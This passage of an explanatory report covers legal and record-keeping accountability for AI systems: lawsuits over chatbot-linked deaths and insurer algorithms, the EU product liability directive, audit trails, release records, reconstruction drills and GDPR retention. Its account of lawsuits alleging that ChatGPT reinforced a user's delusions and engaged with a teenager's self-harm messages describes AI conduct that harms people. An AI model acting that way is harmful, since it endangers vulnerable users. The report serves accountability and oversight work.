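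In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which said that clinical staff or doctors would make the decisions. How employees used the estimate therefore matters more than how the algorithm works. The most revealing evidence so far came from journalists and would not appear in an experiment log. In 2023, the health news site STAT reported on internal documents in which managers set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's estimate.

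In lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots, the family often starts with the conversations. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, found his exchanges with ChatGPT on his phone. Their complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that the company rushed GPT-4o's safety testing to release the model before a competitor's product. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. To prove that OpenAI rushed the tests, the family would need the evaluation log and the record of who approved the release.

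A victim who never used the chatbot may not have the conversations. In December 2025, the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions and that the company had refused to provide the full chats. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, but the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so their internal records will probably not become public through a trial.

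| Case | Records at issue | A major step |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides v. Tesla | Crash video and sensor data | Judge upheld the verdict, February 2026 |
| Mobley v. Workday | Customers that had turned on AI features | Age claim allowed to proceed as a group, May 2025 |
| UnitedHealth | How staff used the algorithm's estimates | Contract claims survived, February 2025 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Chats, moderation flags and safety tests | Family sued, August 2025 |
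| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Chats and the product's design | Settlement agreed, January 2026 |

None of the evidence that has drawn public attention in these five cases came from a model registry or an experiment log. Such records may exist under protective orders, and lawyers may not have known to ask for them. But the evidence that mattered was mostly about what the product did on one occasion or what managers told people to do, and the four routine records don't cover either well.

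### The EU's presumption of defect

Courts in most EU countries have traditionally given claimants much less access to a company's records than American courts do through discovery. Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new law on product liability, narrows the gap for products put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

Under Article 9, a person who has presented enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present complicated evidence, which could include a folder of checkpoints, in a form that people can easily understand.

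Article 10 still requires the injured person to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But the court must presume one or both in certain situations, unless the maker proves otherwise:

| Situation | Presumption |
|---|---|
| The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
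| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

Suppose a clinic's new note-drafting assistant leaves a follow-up test out of a patient's plan, and a treatable cancer spreads. The patient asks the developer for its test results and the logs for that version. If the developer has them but refuses, the court must presume that the assistant was defective. Under Rule 37(e), an American judge could presume that lost records were unfavourable to the developer only after finding that it had meant to deprive the patient of them.

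The outcome is less clear if the developer deleted the logs before anyone complained. It could argue that Article 9 covers only evidence it still has. The patient could reply that the missing logs make proof excessively difficult, and would then have to show only that a defect was likely. The developer would also have fewer records to rebut the resulting presumption of a defect. The directive's introductory text gives a product's failure to log its operation as required by law as an example of a broken safety requirement. People can generally bring claims for up to ten years after a product goes on the market, so a developer that deletes its logs after six months could lack evidence for most of that time.

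The June 11 applicant could not use any of this, because the lender put version 15 into service before the directive's start date. The directive also covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, not discrimination or purely financial loss. Even the patient might win without learning why the developer released the assistant. A developer that can't produce its records may have to pay compensation, but the presumption of a defect doesn't show who approved the release or what they knew.

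## Choosing what to record so that a later investigation can succeed

Nobody at the lender wrote down why version 15 was released, so the June 11 applicant could not have obtained a written reason even by suing. A team has to choose what to record before it knows which model will do harm or what an investigator will ask.

### The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose

In the audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues designed, software writes most of the entries, and people write the ones about decisions.

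| Source | Examples of events | What the entries contain |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Start of fine-tuning, evaluation, saved checkpoint | Code version, dataset version, settings and scores |
| Deployment | Completed deployment, change of rollout, change of serving settings | The live version and its prompts, settings and limits |
| Operation | Request, triggered filter, opened or resolved incident | Times, hashes and short summaries |
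| People | Approval, waiver, attestation (a formal statement, for instance that a licence permits the use of some data) | The responsible person, the reason, the scope, any conditions and links to supporting documents |

Every entry has the same twelve fields: an identifier, the time, the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a space for details, two hashes that connect the entry to the one before it, and an optional signature. The deployment identifier would have saved the lender's investigator the most work. It links a model version to a particular service, so a search for the loan service would have returned the switch to version 15 on June 10 and the switch back on June 12.

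The store is append-only, so staff can add entries, but editing an existing entry breaks the hash chain. Industries can add their own rules, such as requiring an approval entry before a deployment finishes.

For work that crosses company boundaries, Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers. Suppose the lender's data supplier kept a similar trail. The lender's entry for the repayment file would contain the address of the supplier's log, the entry number and a hash of the file. When the supplier corrected the file in July, it would add a new entry, and the investigator would see that the lender had used the May version. The supplier wouldn't have to open its whole log to the lender. But the investigator would still need the May file itself to find the 200 false defaults.

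The researchers built a small Python library to demonstrate the design. It attaches to a common training tool with a few lines of code, logs requests to a live service, and includes a command that asks an approver for a reason and any conditions. It also checks the hash chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match. The demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but the researchers report no test with investigators and no trial in a working company. They call the overhead modest but give no timings. The library leaves out encryption and access controls.

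Later papers have measured how much time and storage this recording takes. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a similar library that takes about 22 microseconds to record an event and 1.21 seconds to check a chain of 100,000. It detected all 2,000 alterations in a test, as any correctly written hash chain should. *CascadeLedger* (2026) reports a recorder for services that combine several language models. It added a median of 0.24 milliseconds to each request and stored about 1.2 kilobytes, excluding the text of the answers. At a million requests a day, the records would take up about 430 gigabytes a year.

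Computing overhead is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. It is less certain that people will write useful entries. The approval entry that Ojewale and colleagues describe has no separate field for objections or rejected alternatives, though a team can add both in the settings file that holds the library's questions.

*Brain API* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, provides some support for including alternatives in the record. It posed six questions that an auditor might ask about a decision. An ordinary log, with one proposal and one verdict, was enough to answer two of them, and a fuller record was enough to answer all six. Of the four questions that only the fuller record could answer, two concerned alternatives. The test was small, with ten decisions, all made by software.

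### The smallest additions to the routine records

A team that isn't ready for a complete audit trail can still close the worst gaps in what it already keeps.

| Question | Routine record that helps | Usual gap | Smallest addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ran? | Registry and serving log | The log names an alias and omits settings such as the approval cut-off | The version number and a deployment identifier in every log entry |
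| How did the team make it? | Experiment log and dataset version | A link to data that may change, and an ambiguous name for the parent model | A hash and summary figures for each input, and the parent's full identifier |
| What did the team know? | Evaluation log and model card | Few results by group, and no sign of who read them | A dated list of tests, with the exact version, the procedure, results by group and who received them |
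| Who decided, and why? | Approval tag or status | A name without reasons | A one-page release record, which the software requires before anyone can move the "production" alias |

The first addition is the most urgent because serving logs disappear long before weights do. It is also among the easiest, since an engineer usually has to change the logging code only once.

The third needs more thought, because software won't log a test that nobody runs. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) counted 5,733 uses of responsible-AI software in 85 projects, and only 118 of them (2.1%) concerned fairness. The list should include the test procedure because, as *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) points out, the meaning of the results can depend on it. For example, "62%" alone could be an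 approval rate or an accuracy score.

Naming the person responsible is harder when an AI agent did much of the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The paper holds whoever directed the work and accepted its results accountable for all of it. A release record could follow the same rule and name that person even if an agent wrote the training script.

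### A completed release record for version 15

The lender could have written the following record on June 10. Like the rest of the case, it is invented. The only change from the earlier story is that this form requires an answer to every objection, whereas Okafor originally approved version 15 without knowing about the analyst's request.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | loan-scoring, version 15, with the full hash of its weights; replaces version 14 |
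| Live settings | Approve scores of 0.60 and above |
| Decision | Release to all applicants on June 10, 2026 |
| Decision-maker | M. Okafor, head of credit risk, who has the authority to delay a launch |
| Reason | More accurate than version 14 (89% against 87%). The advertising campaign starts on June 12. |
| Tests read | Accuracy, May 22, on an earlier checkpoint and not on version 15. Approval by sex, May 27: 75% of men, 74% of women. Approval by age, May 27: 62% over sixty, 79% under. |
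| Test waived | The follow-up test to explain the 17-point age gap, which the ten-point rule requires. D. Hartley, lending manager, waived it on June 9: "No time before the campaign." |
| Objection | P. Varga, analyst, June 8: "I need two weeks to find out why older applicants score so low." Okafor's answer: "Look into it after launch." |
| Alternatives rejected | Keep version 14: less accurate. Have loan officers review every refusal of an applicant over sixty: not enough staff. |
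| Conditions | None |

The record is less than a page long, yet an investigator could learn from it that three people knew about the age gap before the release and that the lender had two safer options. The word "None" is useful too, because a blank field could mean that nobody considered any conditions.

The form might also have changed the decision. Okafor would have seen that the 89% came from a different checkpoint, so the main reason for the release came from a test of the wrong model. But people under pressure approve things despite clear warnings, and the record would not have revealed the supplier's mistake, which nobody at the lender knew about.

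The software should save the record with its date and add its hash to the audit trail. Any later correction by Okafor should be a new entry, so that an investigator can see what Okafor thought in June rather than a version revised with hindsight by October.

### A reconstruction drill

A team can find out whether its records are good enough by investigating one of its own releases before anyone complains:

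1. Pick a release at random from at least six months ago, including versions that the team later withdrew.
2. Pick one output from that period, such as a refusal letter.
3. Write about a dozen questions, three for each of the investigator's four. Examples are "What was the approval cut-off that day?" and "Who objected?"
4. Give the records to someone who had no part in the release. They may not talk to the team, and they have two working days.
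5. Note how long each answer took and which document supports it.
6. Have the team check the answers, and count those that are missing and those that are wrong.

Wrong answers are worse than missing ones. If the reader followed the "production" alias and wrongly named version 14 as the model that refused the June 11 applicant, they would have no reason to keep looking. A reader on the team could miss this gap in the records because they already know the right answer.

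Suppose the reader answers seven of twelve questions correctly in nine hours, gets two wrong and leaves three blank. The team can then fix the gaps in the records behind those five questions and repeat the drill on another release. One drill isn't enough to estimate the quality of all the team's records, since the first release may have been unusually well documented.

No published study appears to have tested whether such drills make later investigations more successful. The closest evidence is about how to measure a drill's results, and comes from the workflow-card study, which scored a language model's answers from records alone. That study suggests an easy first step in which software tries to answer the questions for every release and people repeat the exercise for a few.

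Bodkin and colleagues propose the procedure closest to a drill. Independent auditors would choose a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work that depends on it would stop until they could. This audit tests what those people understand, while a drill tests what would remain if they had all left. Bodkin and colleagues cite a fall in review comments per line of code in leading open-source AI projects, which supports the need for such audits but doesn't show that they work.

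*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends exercises that simulate incidents such as the theft of a model, and says that better incident response still requires empirical testing. In cybersecurity, small groups already talk through invented crises in "tabletop" exercises. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026) describes these as much lighter than technical simulations and suitable for less technical staff. Tabletop exercises are a useful template for a drill, but participants practise responding to a crisis rather than reconstructing an old decision from files.

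### Staff time, security and small teams

If the lender releases a new version every week, and each record takes an hour of an engineer's time and half an hour of Okafor's, the records will take 78 hours a year, or about two working weeks. Two drills a year might add another week. This is a modest amount of time for a bank, but a team that has to write a full record for every experiment will probably start copying old ones. A full record makes most sense for changes that could affect customers in a new way. For a routine retraining that passes every test, a few lines and a link to the last full record would be enough.

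The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* lists further drawbacks: connecting an audit trail to a team's other tools can require custom software, the extra discipline may slow development, and reading the logs afterwards takes time and expertise. Dehghantanha and Homayoun think the harder task is to make such preparation easy and automatic enough that people do it.

For a start-up with two engineers, a sensible minimum would be the model's version number in every log entry, a saved copy of the test results, and a short release note emailed to someone outside the company, such as an accountant or an investor. The email gives the note a date that the engineers can't change. In a company this small, the same person may train and approve a model, and the note can record that.

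An audit trail also creates a security risk because it puts known weaknesses, waived tests and staff names in one place, which would show a thief where to attack. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging who reads the trail, and warn companies not to use it to monitor their workers. Okafor may also write less openly if many people can read the record.

### When privacy law requires deletion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to erase personal data once they have no further purpose for it and any legal retention period has ended. This is difficult in an append-only log, where removing an entry breaks the chain. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, addressed a similar problem in July in its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), which concern ledgers that several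 parties share. Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a ledger that one company runs for itself, but the board suggests its protective measures could be useful there too.

The EDPB doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for keeping data, or the lifetime of a ledger as an automatic retention period. It recommends keeping personal data outside the ledger. The lender could do this in three steps:

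1. Store the applicant's details in an ordinary database, along with a long random string called a salt.
2. Compute a hash of the details and the salt together, and put only that hash in the audit trail.
3. When the retention period ends, delete the details and the salt.

The chain remains valid because the hash is still there, but nobody should be able to connect it to the applicant. The salt is essential because, if the lender hashed only a nine-digit customer number, anyone could hash all one billion possible numbers and find the match.

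Some legal doubt remains because the EDPB treats a hash of personal data as personal data, and Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the board for not explaining further when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous. The deletion also weakens the evidence, because an investigator could still confirm that the trail was intact but could not replay the June 11 application.

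The dispute over ChatGPT's logs shows what can happen when a company hasn't settled this conflict in advance. For months, Wang's preservation order overrode users' deletion requests. A new order on October 9, 2025 ended the general duty to preserve logs, with some exceptions (Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*). When OpenAI later objected on privacy grounds to handing over 20 million logs, the judge held that OpenAI had not shown a risk to users, since the logs would be stripped of identifying details and covered by a protective order (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)).

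Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* describes an opportunity for companies to propose proportionate, privacy-conscious ways of sharing records. A company can do this more easily if it already stores identities separately from the rest of each log entry. It can then keep the version, score and settings for longer than the applicant's name, although a detailed entry may still identify someone even without the name.

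### Retention options and what each loses

A company that can't keep everything has several cheaper or more private options.

| What the company keeps | What an investigator can still do | What the evidence loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes only | Check a file that someone else has kept | The contents, if no other copy exists |
| Summary figures | See totals and rates for the groups that the company chose | Any question that nobody thought of at the time |
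| A random sample of requests | Estimate how often something common happened | Most individual cases and rare harms |
| A sealed copy with a third party | Examine everything, once someone with authority has it opened | Speed, and certainty about the contents until then |

Hashes are most useful when another organisation has a reason to keep the original. Staeves and colleagues note that investigators may be able to get user data from a third party after the company has deleted it. Investigators could then use the lender's hash to confirm that the third party's copy matches the original.

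Sampling a fixed percentage of decisions can fail when a model is in use only briefly. Suppose version 15 scored 3,000 applicants in its two days. A 1% sample would contain about 30 decisions, too few to show much about differences between age groups, and would have a 1% chance of including the June 11 applicant. If the lender instead kept 500 random decisions from each age group for every version, an investigator could estimate the 17-point gap to within about six points. The lender should also keep every case that someone complains about, but separately, because mixing those cases into the random sample would distort the estimate.

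A sample that suits one question may not suit the next. For example, the judge added older ChatGPT logs to the first 20 million. The company's choice of sample can also cause a dispute. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI forced them to accept the sample by misdescribing collections of logs that were already searchable and free of identifying details.

To make a sealed copy, the lender would encrypt the training data and the decision logs, deposit them with an outside firm, and give the key to someone else, such as its auditor. The auditor would release the key only to a court or regulator. Of the four options, a sealed copy preserves the most evidence, and it keeps the lender from quietly changing the files. The lender would still have privacy duties, because the EDPB treats encrypted personal data as personal data. Destroying the key at the end of the retention period makes the copy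 unreadable, at least until someone breaks the encryption.

The outside firm could also lose the files or go out of business. Because nobody looks inside a sealed copy, the lender might not discover until a lawsuit that an engineer had deposited the wrong folder. The auditor could reduce that risk by opening one deposit a year and using it for a reconstruction drill.
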